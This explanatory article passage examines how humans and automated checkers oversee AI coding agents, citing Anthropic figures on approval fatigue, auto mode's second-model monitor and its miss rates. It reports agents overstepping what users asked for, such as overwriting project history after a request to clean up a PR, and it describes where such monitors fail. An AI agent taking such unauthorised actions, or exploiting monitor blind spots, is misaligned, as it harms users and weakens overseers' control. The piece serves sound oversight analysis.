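Anthropic's evidence suggests that people asked to approve an agent's commands mostly don't catch dangerous ones. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced an approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

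If reviewers did equally badly on the 29 attacks in the replay, they would stop about four. This is only an illustration, because the tasks and people differ. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a shop owner, because they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check by default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

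Fatigue only partly explains why reviewers approve dangerous commands. Even early in a session, the testers let through about five in six, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't make reviewers reliable. The content of the request may matter more. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People do seem to read plans, although some of those rejections surely reflect taste more than danger, and most single actions are harmless.

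Many users avoid the question altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's auto mode has a second model check each risky tool call. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

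An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwriting the project's history.

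A refund checker would have the same difficulty. It can easily recognise a $100 payment, but it also has to judge whether the customer's complaint justifies that payment.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is at best a reason to investigate further, because Anthropic had a model grade the sessions, included only users who had agreed to share their data, and didn't assign people to a mode at random. Developers who choose manual approval may have riskier work.

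Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the shop, the agent could issue refunds of up to $100 within the daily limit and ask a manager to approve anything larger. The request should show the order, complaint, recipient and amount together. The runtime must then send exactly what the manager approved, and only once, because a double click can otherwise issue the refund twice.
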